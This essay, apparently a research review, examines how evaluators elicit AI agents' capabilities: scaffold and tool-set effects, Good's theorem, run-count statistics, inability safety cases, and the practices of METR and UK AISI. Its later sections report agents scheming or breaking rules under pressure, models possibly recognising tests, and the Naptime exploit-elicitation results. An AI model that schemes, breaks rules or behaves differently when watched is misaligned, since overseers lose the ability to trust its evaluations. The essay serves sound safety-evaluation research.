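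The total of 147 issues, or 49% of SWE-bench Lite, is also surprisingly high for GPT-4o. The best GPT-4o scaffold in the survey by Guo and colleagues resolved 38.8% of SWE-bench Verified, though the two benchmarks contain different issues. If the best of the five scaffolds used another model or several attempts per issue, the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the scaffold.

Even a better scaffold can miss problems that a simpler one solves. Across its models and benchmarks, *SWE-Doctor* counts 108 cases in which only the new scaffold resolved an issue and 51 in which only Mini-SWE-Agent did. Some of these 51 are probably due to chance.

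### Problems solved only with tools

Guo, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *With Tools or Because of Tools?*, asked which problems an agent solves only because it has tools. They studied Thyme and DeepEyesV2, two agents that answer questions about images and can write code to crop a picture, zoom in or calculate. In one example, an agent is asked what a glove in a photograph is made of. It writes a program that only displays the photograph again, then answers. A model without tools answers correctly on its first attempt.

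They compared each agent with the same agent instructed not to write code, and with a similar model trained without tool calls. For 93.2% of the problems that DeepEyesV2 solved with tools, at least one of these alternatives also succeeded. For Thyme, the figure was 96.0%. Tools may have been necessary for the remaining 6.8% and 4.0%.

The agents also got some questions wrong with tools that they got right without them. Among the questions on which DeepEyesV2 called a tool, 9.3% were right only with tools and 9.4% were right only without them. For Thyme, the figures were 4.5% and 4.0%. These gains and losses nearly cancel out, so they would barely change an average score. Guo, Yu and colleagues don't separate them from the ordinary variation between repeated runs, so tools may have caused fewer gains and losses than the figures suggest.

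These results come from two agents working on tasks where the model already has the image in its context. A tool that crops the image can make a detail easier to see, but it adds no information. The invoice-repair agent, by contrast, can get the results of the shop's tests only by running them.

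## Whether the fullest scaffold gives an upper bound on capability

Liu tested all 32 combinations of five components. A tester with 100 tools has 2^100 possible selections, about 10^30, and can run only a few. A single run with every tool visible would save a great deal of work if it showed the most the model could achieve with any selection. The argument that it does has four steps. In it, A is a set of tools, and B is a larger set that contains A.

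1. Every plan open to an agent with A is also open to it with B.
2. So the best plan open to it with B is at least as good as the best plan with A.
3. So the agent performs at least as well with B as with A.
4. So its score with B is an upper bound on its score with any selection of tools from B.

Steps 1 and 2 concern the plans available to an agent, while step 3 concerns how well it performs. An agent's score is the score of its best available plan, minus a shortfall for choosing or carrying out something worse. Extra tools don't lower the best plan's score (step 2), but they can increase the shortfall. Suppose the 5 original tools in the invoice example already allow a perfect repair. The other 95 then can't improve the best plan, and the drop from 70 successful runs to 55 is entirely due to a larger shortfall.

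### Plans that a fuller scaffold rules out

Even step 1 has exceptions. At the average size of tool definitions in Anthropic's five workplace services, 100 definitions take up 95,000 tokens and leave 105,000 of a 200,000-token window. A plan that needs 150,000 tokens of code in context at once fits in that window with 5 tools but not with 100.

Step 1 also holds only for components the agent can ignore. An agent can leave a new tool unused and still follow any plan it could before, but an agent that obeys an instruction to plan before every action can no longer act straight away. Most of Liu's components were instructions of this kind. Compaction is similar, since an agent usually can't refuse to have its history shortened. So the argument fails at step 1 for a scaffold full of instructions and memory features. Steps 1 and 2 are true if B adds only tools and the window has plenty of space.

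### An ideal chooser

Step 3 also holds for an ideal chooser, which always finds and follows the best plan. Its shortfall is zero with any set of tools, so adding tools can't make it do worse.

Extra tools also add text, which doesn't hurt an ideal chooser either. The statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967 that such a chooser, if able to look at new evidence for free before deciding, should never expect to do worse by looking. *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* (Torsell, 2024) sets out the proof and traces earlier versions of the idea to Frank Ramsey, Janina Hosiasson and L. J. Savage.

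Suppose the chooser has several possible acts and is unsure which of several hypotheses *H*_i is true. The value of act *j* if *H*_i is true is *u*_ij. Without looking, the chooser takes the act with the highest expected value, which is

max over *j* of Σ_i P(*H*_i) *u*_ij

If the chooser looks first, the evidence can come out in several ways, *E*_k, and the chooser takes the best act for each outcome. The expected value is then

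Σ_k [ max over *j* of Σ_i P(*H*_i) P(*E*_k | *H*_i) *u*_ij ]

The second value can't be lower than the first. A chooser who looks can pick a different act for each outcome, but can also pick the same act every time, which gives exactly the value of not looking.

In the invoice example, suppose the bug has a 60% chance of being in the discount code and a 40% chance of being in the tax code, and the agent can edit only one of them. Without further information, it should edit the discount code, and it succeeds 60% of the time. Suppose it then finds a wiki page that gives one of the two as the bug's location and is right 80% of the time, wherever the bug is. An ideal chooser follows the page and succeeds 80% of the time. If the page is right only 55% of the time, editing the discount code is the better choice whichever location the page gives. The ideal chooser therefore ignores the page and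 still succeeds 60% of the time, but an agent that follows the page succeeds only 55% of the time, less often than it would without the wiki.

The theorem assumes that looking uses no resources and that the chooser updates its beliefs correctly and then picks the act with the highest expected value. Good's proof also assumes that the chooser learns the evidence with certainty, but *The Total Evidence Theorem for Probability Kinematics* (Graves, 1989) extended the result to uncertain evidence. Even Good's version covers an unreliable wiki page, because the chooser can be certain of what the page says without being certain that it is right. The theorem also requires that looking not change what the acts will achieve, so it would not cover a test tool that also resets the shop's database. *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem* calls the conclusion false as it is usually stated and examines the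 proof's assumptions.

Wheeler reports the standard view that apparent exceptions to the theorem involve a hidden cost of learning. A defender of step 3 could likewise count the attention a language model gives to surplus text as such a cost. That would save the theorem but not step 3, because the extra text would no longer be free. Language models also update less well than an ideal chooser, who would ignore a useless document. In experiments by Lee and colleagues, a single misleading document more than halved Gemini 2.5 Pro's score on one benchmark, although it removed nothing from the question.

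Torsell also describes how Good applied his result to evidence that a person already has. Good treated this evidence as a record and consulting it as one more observation. Consulting it is worthwhile as long as it takes negligible effort. An agent's history is such a record, but a model with a long history receives all of it at every step, whether or not it is worth consulting.

### When extra tools pay off

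Since real agents have a shortfall, a larger tool set does better only if it makes enough additional tasks solvable to outweigh the additional mistakes. A simple model gives the break-even point. Let *c* be coverage, here the share of tasks for which the agent has every tool it needs, and let *s* be its selection accuracy at each of *k* calls. If one wrong choice ruins the task and nothing else goes wrong, the agent's success rate is *c* × *s*^*k*. The larger set B therefore beats A only if

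*c*_B / *c*_A > (*s*_A / *s*_B)^*k*

Suppose selection accuracy is 0.98 with A and 0.95 with B. If a task takes a single call, B needs to make only 3% more tasks solvable than A does to match A's success rate. If it takes 20 calls, (0.98/0.95)^20 is 1.86, so B needs to make 86% more tasks solvable. Coverage can't exceed 100%, so B can't match A on 20-call tasks if A already covers more than about 54% of them.

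| Calls per task | Extra tasks B must make solvable | B can't win if A covers more than |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3% | 97% |
| 5 | 17% | 86% |
| 10 | 36% | 73% |
| 20 | 86% | 54% |
| 50 | 373% | 21% |

If A already includes everything the tasks need, as in the invoice example, the left side of the inequality is 1, and any loss of selection accuracy makes B perform worse than A.

The formula assumes that wrong choices are independent and that the agent never recovers from one. Both assumptions make the larger set look worse than it often is. If the agent repairs nine in ten of its wrong choices, the effective accuracies are 0.998 and 0.995, and over 20 calls B needs only 6% more solvable tasks. Recovery is common in some settings. Nova 2 Lite, for example, completed every task that Babu and Iyer gave it despite its wrong calls. Errors may also cluster. If the agent made either all 20 choices in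 a task correctly or none of them, success would depend on a single accuracy of 0.98 or 0.95, and the required gain would fall to 3%.

The formula leaves out the tools' other effects. A tool that fetches all the pages of a product list at once may reduce 20 calls to 3. But the tasks that only B can solve may be harder than the rest, in which case B needs more of them to offset its losses. The 86% therefore illustrates how small losses compound, and a tester would have to measure coverage, accuracy and recovery to know whether the extra tools help or hurt a real agent.

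### What can be said for the fullest scaffold

Stronger models' performance drops less when more tools are in context. In Anthropic's tests, having every tool in context hurt Claude Opus 4.5's performance much less than Opus 4's. Liu found that with Claude Haiku 4.5, there was almost no gap between the full scaffold and the best smaller one. If this trend continues, step 3 may become nearly true for ordinary tasks.

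But people also give stronger models longer tasks, where a small loss can matter again. With selection accuracies of 0.999 and 0.998 and no recovery, B needs only 2% more solvable tasks over 20 calls, but 65% more over 500. A tester also cannot assume that a new model handles clutter better than its predecessor. Opus 4.7 was better than Opus 4.6 at software engineering but much worse at finding the right passage in a long conversation. To learn whether a particular model loses nothing, a tester has to run it with fewer tools, which the four-step argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

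A better defence is for the scaffold to show only the 5 original tools and let the model search for the other 95. Until the agent searches, its context is almost the same as with 5 tools, so it should do almost as well. This nearly restores step 3, and it is probably the best design for a tester who has time for only one.

It still doesn't guarantee the step, because the model may search unnecessarily, and a search for a way to run the tests will return the wrong test runner along with the right one. The tester also has to decide which tools to keep in view. That's easy for the invoice repair, but in a mixed set of 100 tasks, different tasks will need different tools in view. The model will then do worse on some tasks because it didn't search for a tool that another design would have kept in view.

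Defenders of large tool sets are right that some tasks need many tools. Babu and Iyer's agents did much better with 100 tools than with 5, because a crude filter often removed a tool that the task required. A tester who ran only the small scaffold would have underestimated those models badly. This shows that an agent needs the tools for its task, but not that its score with every tool is an upper bound on its capability.

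Even if the fullest scaffold has the highest score, it may not give an upper bound on what a user can do. Suppose an agent solves 50 of 100 tasks with tool set A and 60 with the fullest scaffold, B, and that 40 tasks are in both groups. B has the better score, but a user who picks the right tool set for each task can solve 70. Someone planning a particular attack cares about one task, and it may be among the 10 that the agent solves only with A.

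All these errors make the agent look less capable than it is. The fullest scaffold's score is a lower bound on capability, because the agent did achieve it. If that score is high enough to call for safeguards, it doesn't matter much that another scaffold would have scored higher. But if the score is low and the tester treats it as an upper bound, the tester will underestimate the risk. A skilled user can exceed that score without secret knowledge or extra training, as in the invoice example, where the user does it by deleting 95 tools.

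### Which scaffolds an upper bound covers

An upper bound has to say which scaffolds it covers, and the claim gets harder to support as the class grows.

If an agent using a particular scaffold fails all 50 independent attempts at a task, its success rate with that scaffold is below about 6% per attempt, with 95% confidence. But if the true rate were 5%, a user who could make 50 attempts and tell when one had worked would have a 92% chance of succeeding at least once.

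A bound over the scaffolds known today has to hold for every selection from the available tools, prompts and memory features, including selections nobody has tried. If step 3 were true, the four-step argument would establish this bound only for selections from the parts the tester has. A debugger that the tester left out of B could still raise the score.

No experiment alone can establish an upper bound on capability that covers future scaffolds, because those scaffolds have not been written yet. Such a bound also requires a forecast of how much scaffolds will improve.

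How far ahead a developer must look depends partly on how it releases the model. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024), in *Safety case template for frontier AI*, point out that nobody can effectively take an openly released model offline, because people can copy and redistribute it. The argument for its safety therefore needs more foresight. The developer of a hosted model can revise its assessment when a better scaffold appears and withdraw the model if necessary. Goemans and colleagues add that harm may occur before monitoring catches it and that developers have strong incentives not to shut a model down.

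Many published claims don't specify a class of scaffolds. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic evaluations, argues that when a claim about a model's capabilities leaves out the prompts, tools and scaffolding, it is a claim about one testing configuration.

### The case that evaluations can't give upper bounds

Barnett and Thiergart (2024), writing for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argue in *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* that evaluations cannot establish an upper bound on a model's capabilities. In their view, a model that completes a task has shown it can do at least that much, but a failure is only weak evidence that it lacks the ability, because testers have no principled way to tell whether their elicitation was the best possible. The model might succeed with further training, a new scaffold or a new way of interacting with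 it. A model that can do most parts of a dangerous task might also learn the missing part from examples in its context.

Their main example is Project Naptime, a scaffold that Glazunov and Brand (2024) built at Project Zero, Google's team of security researchers. Earlier that year, Meta had released CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark that includes tests of whether a model can exploit programming errors called buffer overflows. The model received a program's source code and had to reply with only an input that would exploit it. It couldn't reason in writing or try anything out. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.05 out of 1, and Meta's researchers concluded that language models had some way to go before they were likely to disrupt cyberattack and defence.

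Glazunov and Brand gave the model room to reason, up to 16 steps, and tools for browsing the code, running Python scripts and watching the program in a debugger. The model reported its result through a fourth tool, and the software checked it automatically. GPT-4 Turbo scored 0.71 with one attempt per problem and 1.00 with ten.

Barnett and Thiergart present these figures as the share of vulnerabilities that the model exploited, but the benchmark gives partial credit, so the original 0.05 doesn't mean that the model fully exploited one in twenty. This makes the contrast greater, because when Glazunov and Brand reran Meta's prompt, every answer that earned any points was only a partial solution. More attempts don't explain the improvement, since 20 attempts with the old prompt scored only 0.20.

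The other results are less often cited. The table compares the single-answer prompt with Naptime on the buffer overflows and on a second set of tests, in which the model must crash a program. The results for the second set are from the corrected version, from which Glazunov and Brand had removed an unintended easy solution. Both methods had the same crash-detection software.

| Model | Overflow, 1 try: prompt / Naptime | Crash, 1 try: prompt / Naptime | Crash, 10 tries: prompt / Naptime |
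|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0.01 / 0.04 | 0.22 / 0.19 | 0.32 / 0.32 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.02 / 0.71 | 0.26 / 0.32 | 0.32 / 0.51 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 0.00 / 0.01 | 0.14 / 0.28 | 0.19 / 0.42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 0.01 / 0.40 | 0.27 / 0.22 | 0.32 / 0.51 |

On the crash tests, two of the four models scored slightly lower with the tools than without them when they had one attempt. The differences are small and may be chance, but a tester could easily rank the scaffolds wrongly, since Gemini 1.5 Pro scored higher without tools on one attempt and much higher with them on ten. Glazunov and Brand think that a model needs a certain level of ability before it can benefit from a complex environment, and that a simpler one would probably help the smaller models. They also warn against "overwhelming the LLMs" with powerful tools. Small changes to the prompt also affected scores. Gemini 1.5 Flash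 scored 0.26 on the overflow tests with 20 attempts, and up to 0.72 when the prompt told it to find and exploit a vulnerability.

Naptime is strong evidence against treating a low score from a poor scaffold as a ceiling. It is weaker evidence against a ceiling estimated after months of serious effort, because Meta had made little effort to elicit the ability in its test. Naptime also used four carefully chosen tools, so it doesn't support the idea that testers should load everything they have.

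The better a search was, the more its failure should reassure a tester. Suppose a tester thinks it 50% likely that a model can carry out a certain attack. If the search would find the ability 90% of the time when it exists, finding nothing lowers the probability to 9%. If it would find the ability only 20% of the time, the probability falls only to 44%. Barnett and Thiergart's strongest point is that testers don't know how likely their search was to find the ability. Testers can get some guidance by counting how often later work beat past searches, but a new model may respond to different methods.

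Barnett and Thiergart do allow a more limited bound. To judge whether people could misuse a model, a tester needs to know only what attackers could get out of it, not everything it could ever do. In principle, testers can establish this if they are better at elicitation than the attackers. Testers may have advantages, such as access to versions of the model without safety training and the ability to train it for dangerous tasks, but these help only while nobody steals the model. Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet this standard, particularly when the attackers are states. They think the approach fails for an AI system that pursues its own aims, because such a system might use abilities that no human had elicited.

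### Replies from safety cases

Developers still need a way to argue that a model is safe to release. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe for a particular use. An inability case is a safety case based on the claim that the model can't do the dangerous thing, even without safeguards.

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2025) uses inability cases. Under its approach, testers should look for the score that a motivated bad actor would be likely to reach with a comparable amount of fine-tuning, prompting and computation. They should also test versions of the model without safety measures that suppress its abilities. Shah and colleagues cite Naptime as an example of why a developer shouldn't release a model widely without serious elicitation.

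Shah and colleagues accept much of Barnett and Thiergart's premise. They write that there will always be some way to improve a model's score, so "there is no clear boundary" for how much elicitation is enough. Testers could put in more effort than any attacker, adjusted for quality, but Shah and colleagues consider that too conservative and leave the question open. Running only the fullest scaffold would not meet this standard, because deleting tools takes so little effort that a motivated attacker would surely try it.

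Goemans and colleagues, at the Centre for the Governance of AI and what was then the UK AI Safety Institute, describe in more detail what an inability case for cyberattacks would need. One claim in such a case is that the testers did not under-elicit the model. To support this claim for capable attackers, the testers try better prompts, tools, scaffolds and fine-tuning over several rounds, until the model makes no more spurious failures and further effort brings diminishing returns. They shouldn't stop while they know of a method that would predictably bring a large improvement. After that, they should watch public leaderboards for new techniques that work on similar models.

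The template also lists "defeaters", or ways its own argument could fail. One is that some people who find a better technique will keep it secret. Another is that a state may have better training data than the testers, such as a private collection of software vulnerabilities. Goemans and colleagues propose to allow for both by setting a conservative threshold, for example acting at a success rate of 50% if an agent becomes dangerous at 60%. That margin would catch an agent that scored 55% with clutter and 70% without it. No reasonable margin would have covered GPT-4 Turbo's rise from 0.02 to 0.71, so conservative thresholds work only if the testers have already done most of the elicitation.

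Both replies replace an upper bound on the model's capability with a bound on what certain people could do with the model for some period. Evidence can support this more modest claim to some degree, but developers don't always provide that evidence. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) criticises one provider for listing its elicitation methods without showing that they match the efforts of likely attackers. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026) treats a provider's own evaluation as a lower bound, since an outsider with a better scaffold may exceed it, and concludes that independent testers need access and resources too.

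Adding more tests doesn't necessarily make an upper bound more reliable. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) describes a review of Google DeepMind's argument that a model lacked the abilities needed for scheming, or covertly working against its developers. One objection was that the tests of stealth were less independent than their number suggested. Similarly, if a tester runs 50 different tasks in one cluttered scaffold, all 50 results may be too low for the same reason.

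### Why the argument doesn't carry over to propensities

Testers also want to know an agent's propensities, meaning how it tends to behave, for instance how often it breaks a rule to finish a task. An agent with every tool available has the most opportunities to behave badly, but step 1 gives even less support to the idea that it would show its worst behaviour than to the idea that it sets an upper bound on capability.

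More tools give an agent more ways to misbehave, but the worst available plan is a poor guide to what the agent will do, because an agent isn't normally trying to find the worst behaviour open to it. For capability, step 2 compares the best plans, and testers can at least assume that the agent is trying to find a good one. Even an ideal chooser could break fewer rules with more tools. If an agent deletes a log file because it has no permitted way to free up disk space, giving it a permitted way may remove the reason to break the rule.

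Experiments show that one option can greatly change how an agent behaves. Elstner summarises tests in which removing a single tool could reduce the rate of scheming from 59% to 7%, while more oversight sometimes raised it. *Instrumental Choices* (2026) found that agents rarely broke rules to complete a task, and that making the forbidden shortcut more useful or indispensable had more effect than raising the stakes. A tool that makes the shortcut unnecessary should therefore reduce rule-breaking. *PropensityBench* (2025) applies this kind of pressure by giving the agent a permitted tool and a harmful one, making the permitted tool return errors, and recording whether the agent switches.

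Clutter can also hide an agent's propensity to misbehave. An agent that would use a harmful tool may overlook it among 100 others, or fail to call it correctly, and so appear well behaved. A low rate of misbehaviour in the fullest scaffold could therefore result from a lack of capability. Good behaviour in a test also doesn't prove much about other situations. Barnett and Thiergart argue that tests which tempt a model to do harm can reveal misalignment but can't provide robust evidence of alignment, since a model may recognise that it is being tested.

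*Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026), a study at the UK AI Security Institute, measured how 12 features of 11 simulated workplaces affected unsanctioned behaviour, using more than 600,000 responses from 23 models. The features with the largest effects were mostly instructions to pursue a goal, to avoid actions that humans would disapprove of, and to act independently or consult humans. A conflict between the AI's goal and the humans' goals also had a large effect. The presence of substantial irrelevant content was not among the features with the largest effects. For propensities, there may be no fullest scaffold to test, because a scaffold can include every tool at once but can't sensibly combine an instruction to act independently with one to consult a human first.

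## How testers can search for the strongest configuration

The fullest scaffold may not be the strongest, so a tester has to compare configurations, meaning different choices of tools, prompts and limits for the same model. Each optional tool can be included or left out, which doubles the number of possible sets. Twenty optional tools give 2^20, or 1,048,576, sets, and varying the prompts or context limits adds more configurations.

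A small systematic search tests the full set and then the 20 sets that each lack one tool, for a total of 21 configurations. This finds a tool that does harm on its own, like the second test runner in the invoice example. It misses harm that two tools can each cause, because removing one leaves the other. Suppose the outdated rounding rule is on the company wiki and someone has also pasted it into the team chat. Removing only one of those tools doesn't help, because the agent still finds the rule through the other. Testing the removal of every pair would add 190 configurations. The tester could instead remove a whole group of tools at once, such as those that search company documents, but that requires guessing which tools belong together.

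### How many runs a comparison takes

An agent doesn't succeed at the same tasks every time, so the tester needs enough runs to tell a real difference from luck. If the true success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, the number of runs needed for each configuration is about

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, counting differences in either direction. The 0.84 sets the test's power, its chance of detecting a real difference, at 80%.

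| True success rates | Runs per configuration | Runs for 21 configurations |
|---|---|---|
| 50% and 52% | 9,800 | 206,000 |
| 50% and 55% | 1,560 | 32,800 |
| 50% and 60% | 385 | 8,100 |
| 55% and 70% | 160 | 3,400 |

The last row has the rates from the invoice example. With only 100 runs per configuration, a tester would miss a real difference of that size about 40% of the time.

Comparing the full set with 20 others also creates 20 chances of a false alarm. If the comparisons were independent and no tool made any difference, at least one would look significant 64% of the time. Dividing the 5% significance threshold by 20 corrects for this, but raises the number of runs needed from 1,560 to about 2,970.

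Running every configuration on the same tasks reduces the number of runs needed, because differences in difficulty between tasks then cancel out. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, among tasks that human experts finish in one and a half to three hours, GPT-5 always completes about a third, never completes another third, and is inconsistent on the rest. If removing a tool raises success on the inconsistent third from 50% to 65% and changes nothing else, overall success rises from 50% to 55%. About 500 runs per configuration are then enough to detect the gain, though the result applies only to those tasks.

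### Why the best score is too high

The configuration with the highest score is usually one that was both good and lucky. If *K* configurations are equally good, the highest score exceeds their true success rate *p* by about

*m* × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

on average, where *n* is the number of runs per configuration and *m* is the average size of the largest of *K* draws from a standard normal distribution. For 21 configurations, *m* is 1.89. The table gives the excess in percentage points when the true rate is 50%.

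| Configurations tried | 100 runs each | 1,560 runs each |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.8 | 1.5 |
| 21 | 9.4 | 2.4 |
| 100 | 12.5 | 3.2 |
| 1,000 | 16.2 | 4.1 |

Testers can fix this by choosing the configuration on a set of development tasks and then running it unchanged on a fresh set of test tasks. The luck that helped it score highest on the first set won't carry over to the second. Repeating the development tasks would also remove that luck, but it wouldn't reveal whether the tester had fitted the prompts to those tasks. METR recommends this split in its elicitation guidelines and treats a much higher score on the development tasks than on the test tasks as a sign of overfitting. If testers use the test tasks to choose again, those tasks are no longer fresh.

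A noisy search can pick the wrong configuration as well as produce a score that is too high, though someone looking for a ceiling might not mind the high score. Suppose that one of 21 configurations truly succeeds 60% of the time and the others 50%, and that each gets 100 runs. The best configuration gets the top score only about 55% of the time. The top score averages about 62%, and the chosen configuration's score on fresh tasks averages about 55.5%. The best configuration's true rate lies between these averages. This holds in general for tasks of the same kind, so a tester who wants a ceiling over the configurations tried should report both scores.

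### Ways to search

A tester who knows how to solve a task can test one extra configuration, in which the agent has only the tools that the solution needs. If the agent scores higher with these tools than with the full set, by more than chance would explain, the full set's score was not the best it could achieve. In *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*, a study from the UK AI Security Institute, the agent had five tools, including a shell, Python and programs for taking apart compiled software. A short list like this can hint at the solution, and it can leave out a tool that a different solution would need. The hint is acceptable when the tester wants to know what a skilled attacker could achieve. Shah and colleagues give their red teams extra advantages, such as full knowledge of a model's safeguards, because a real attacker may put in much more effort.

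Testing random sets of tools takes fewer runs than removing one tool at a time. In each run, the software includes each optional tool independently with a probability of 50%. After 3,120 runs, each of the 20 tools has been present in about 1,560 runs and absent from the rest, so the tester can estimate all 20 effects with about a tenth of the 32,800 runs needed to remove tools one at a time. The tester can also detect the harm from the outdated rule in the wiki and the chat. Half of the runs without the wiki also lack the chat, so if the rule lowers the score by 15 points, each tool appears to lower it by 7.5.

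These are average effects across many sets, and a tool may have a different effect in the full scaffold. Tasks that need several optional tools are also hard to test this way, because only one run in 16 includes any particular four. The tester should therefore keep the essential tools in every set. Random sampling gives only a weak guarantee of finding the best set. A sample of 300 sets has a 95% chance of including at least one of the best 1%, but that 1% contains more than 10,000 sets, and the best of them may be far better than the one sampled. The tester would still need many runs to identify which sampled set is the good one.

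Letting the model choose its own tools, for example through tool search, adds only one configuration to test. The score then depends partly on how well the model searches, so a failure may mean that the model lacked the ability to do the task or that it never found the right tool. Testers can distinguish the two by comparing this result with the model's result on the same task when it is given the short list of tools.

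Another model can also do the searching. In *ReCreate*, Hao and colleagues start with a minimal scaffold. A second agent reads the records of its runs, works out why they succeeded or failed, and proposes changes to the scaffold's prompts, procedures, tools or memory. Before applying any changes, the software combines the proposals from several tasks and keeps those that seem to apply generally. It then measures the final scaffold on separate test tasks. Across thirteen settings, the resulting scaffolds consistently beat human-designed ones.

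Reading the records can reveal problems that scores are too noisy to show. In one case, coding agents committed their changes before submitting them, which made the submission empty. Adding a check before submission raised the success rate by just over 2%. A tester comparing only scores would need about 9,800 runs per configuration to establish a 2-point gain near a 50% success rate. Hao and colleagues also report that ADAS, an earlier method guided by scores, cost about $500 to produce a single agent using only 20 sample tasks. An automated search can find configurations the tester never thought of, but it may stop at one that small changes can't improve, even though a very different one would do better.

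Finally, the tester can pool the results and count a task as solved if any configuration solved it. This suits a threat in which the attacker can try many set-ups and recognise success. If the scoring is sound, each solved task shows that the model can do it with some scaffold, and the tester doesn't need fresh tasks to establish this. However, the pooled total isn't the success rate of any one scaffold. It may also be higher because of the extra runs rather than the variety of scaffolds, so the tester needs to compare it with a single scaffold given the same total number of runs.

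None of these methods shows that an unsolved task is beyond the model. They show how hard somebody looked, and where.

### Two small searches

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) compared three scaffolds on five models. The first was ReAct, a loop in which the model alternates between reasoning and acting. The second divided the work between a planner, an actor and a rater, and the third had the model write a full plan before using any tools. With 139 questions and three attempts at each, even this small search required 6,255 runs, of which 5,907 finished.

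On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's best and worst scaffolds were 14 points apart when technical errors counted as failures, and 28 points apart when Starace excluded the affected runs. On the easier questions, the gap was only 3 points with the affected runs excluded. A tester who chose a scaffold using easy development tasks could therefore have missed a large difference on hard ones. The most capable Anthropic model gained most from the structured scaffolds on the harder questions, although Starace had expected more capable models to be less sensitive to the scaffold.

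The simple loop also had somewhat different tools, including a web browser in place of the others' search tool, so the structure of the scaffolds may not explain the whole gap. Some of the smaller gaps may be due to chance. GPT-5.5's best and worst scaffolds differed by 6 points on the harder questions, but with 258 runs each, the best and worst of three equally good scaffolds would differ by about 5 points by chance. Starace notes that the confidence interval for this gap excludes zero, but it usually would even if the scaffolds were equally good, because the highest score minus the lowest can't be negative.

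*The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* found smaller differences, of 0 to 8 points between scaffolds running the same model, and only the largest was clearly not due to chance. Tokens used per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. For somebody with a fixed budget, that can matter more than a few points, because a scaffold that uses fewer tokens allows more attempts.

### What METR does

METR's guidelines ask for the best-performing version of a scaffold. They let testers run only some versions if they justify this, and set no minimum number. METR distinguishes "spurious" failures, "real" failures and "tradeoffs". Many failures that involve tools or context are tradeoffs, where a fix for one task may cause failures on another. Examples are using one tool too often, or shortening the history so much that important information is lost. Testers may fix such failures during the final test,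 which in effect allows a different configuration for each task, or fix them only on the development tasks and accept those that remain.

At the end, the testers declare that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically, and that any safety margin they used is large enough. The guidelines don't specify a size for this margin. METR concedes that another team trying 100 strategies might find a large gain within a week, but doesn't require testers to rule that out.

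An early experiment gives some idea of the margin. METR (2024) built four increasingly elaborate scaffolds for GPT-4 and ran them on 195 tasks. The simplest, with only a command line and Python, succeeded 30% of the time. The most elaborate, which had many more tools and used a second model to pick the best of eight possible actions at each step, succeeded 38% of the time. The difference wasn't statistically significant. By the formula above, detecting it reliably would take about 550 runs per scaffold, and METR had 249. METR also added the tools all at once and changed the prompts in the same step, so the experiment doesn't show what the tools contributed. Two scaffolds made by others did noticeably worse than METR's simplest one.

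*Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compared METR's own scaffolds with those of the developers. METR ran Claude Opus 4.5 in ReAct and Claude Code, and GPT-5 in Codex and Triframe, a METR scaffold in which copies of the model propose several actions and rate them. It measured each agent's time horizon, the length of task (in human working time) at which the agent succeeds half the time. When METR repeatedly resampled its data, Claude Code beat ReAct in 50.7% of the samples, and Codex beat Triframe in 14.5%. Neither difference is statistically significant.

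METR also raised the total token budget for Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million, which barely changed the preliminary result. This budget covers a whole run, so raising it doesn't test how much context the model should see at each step. METR doesn't report any tests with individual tools removed, and it added no margin.

METR's page on current time horizons describes the usual procedure. The testers choose a scaffold, fix spurious failures on a small development set, and then run the agent six times on each task in a larger test set. That comes to about 1,000 runs and takes at least one to two weeks. Removing 20 tools one at a time, with 1,560 runs per configuration, would take about 33 times as many. The page doesn't give the number of scaffolds tried for each model or mention varying tool sets or context limits. According to Starace, METR's paper on the method treats the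 published figures as reasonable lower bounds, and METR spent two to three engineer-weeks tuning scaffolds for two of the models and less on the rest.

### What the UK AI Security Institute and others do

In a checklist for its own elicitation experiments, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tells researchers to set a baseline, run a pilot study, keep test data out of development, and report negative results as well as positive ones so that colleagues don't repeat failed attempts. The public summary of the checklist doesn't specify a number of configurations or a margin.

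UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, which covers models released up to October 2025, normally uses ten attempts per task. It doesn't say how many scaffolds were used for each result. In an appendix, the institute acknowledges that it may underestimate models' maximum capabilities, partly because it doesn't always run scaffolding experiments tailored to the model or use as much computation as it could. The report doesn't add a numerical margin to account for this.

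UK AISI has compared scaffolds on SWE-bench. In late 2024, the best agents built outside the institute had an average success rate almost 40% higher than the best model in a minimal scaffold. The gap has since narrowed, but UK AISI can't tell whether scaffolds now matter less, the benchmark has become too easy, or scaffold developers haven't caught up with the newest models. In November 2024, the institute also offered a bounty for new agent scaffolds.

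Instead of using a fixed margin, a tester can retest when better methods appear. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists new tools, longer context windows and new agent frameworks among the changes that may call for another test. Retesting works only if somebody notices the new method before an attacker uses it.

NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI testing bodies, mostly refers readers of its best-practice document to other texts for scaffold design, including METR's example protocol. Under that protocol, which METR (2024) published with its guidelines, testers do their elicitation on development tasks before they run the test tasks.

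Under the template by Goemans and colleagues, a developer that makes an inability case must explain why its evaluation is sufficient evidence that the model can't do the task. For an agent with many tools, a convincing explanation would include which configurations the developer tried, how many times it ran each one, how it chose the best one, and how that one scored on tasks not used to choose it.
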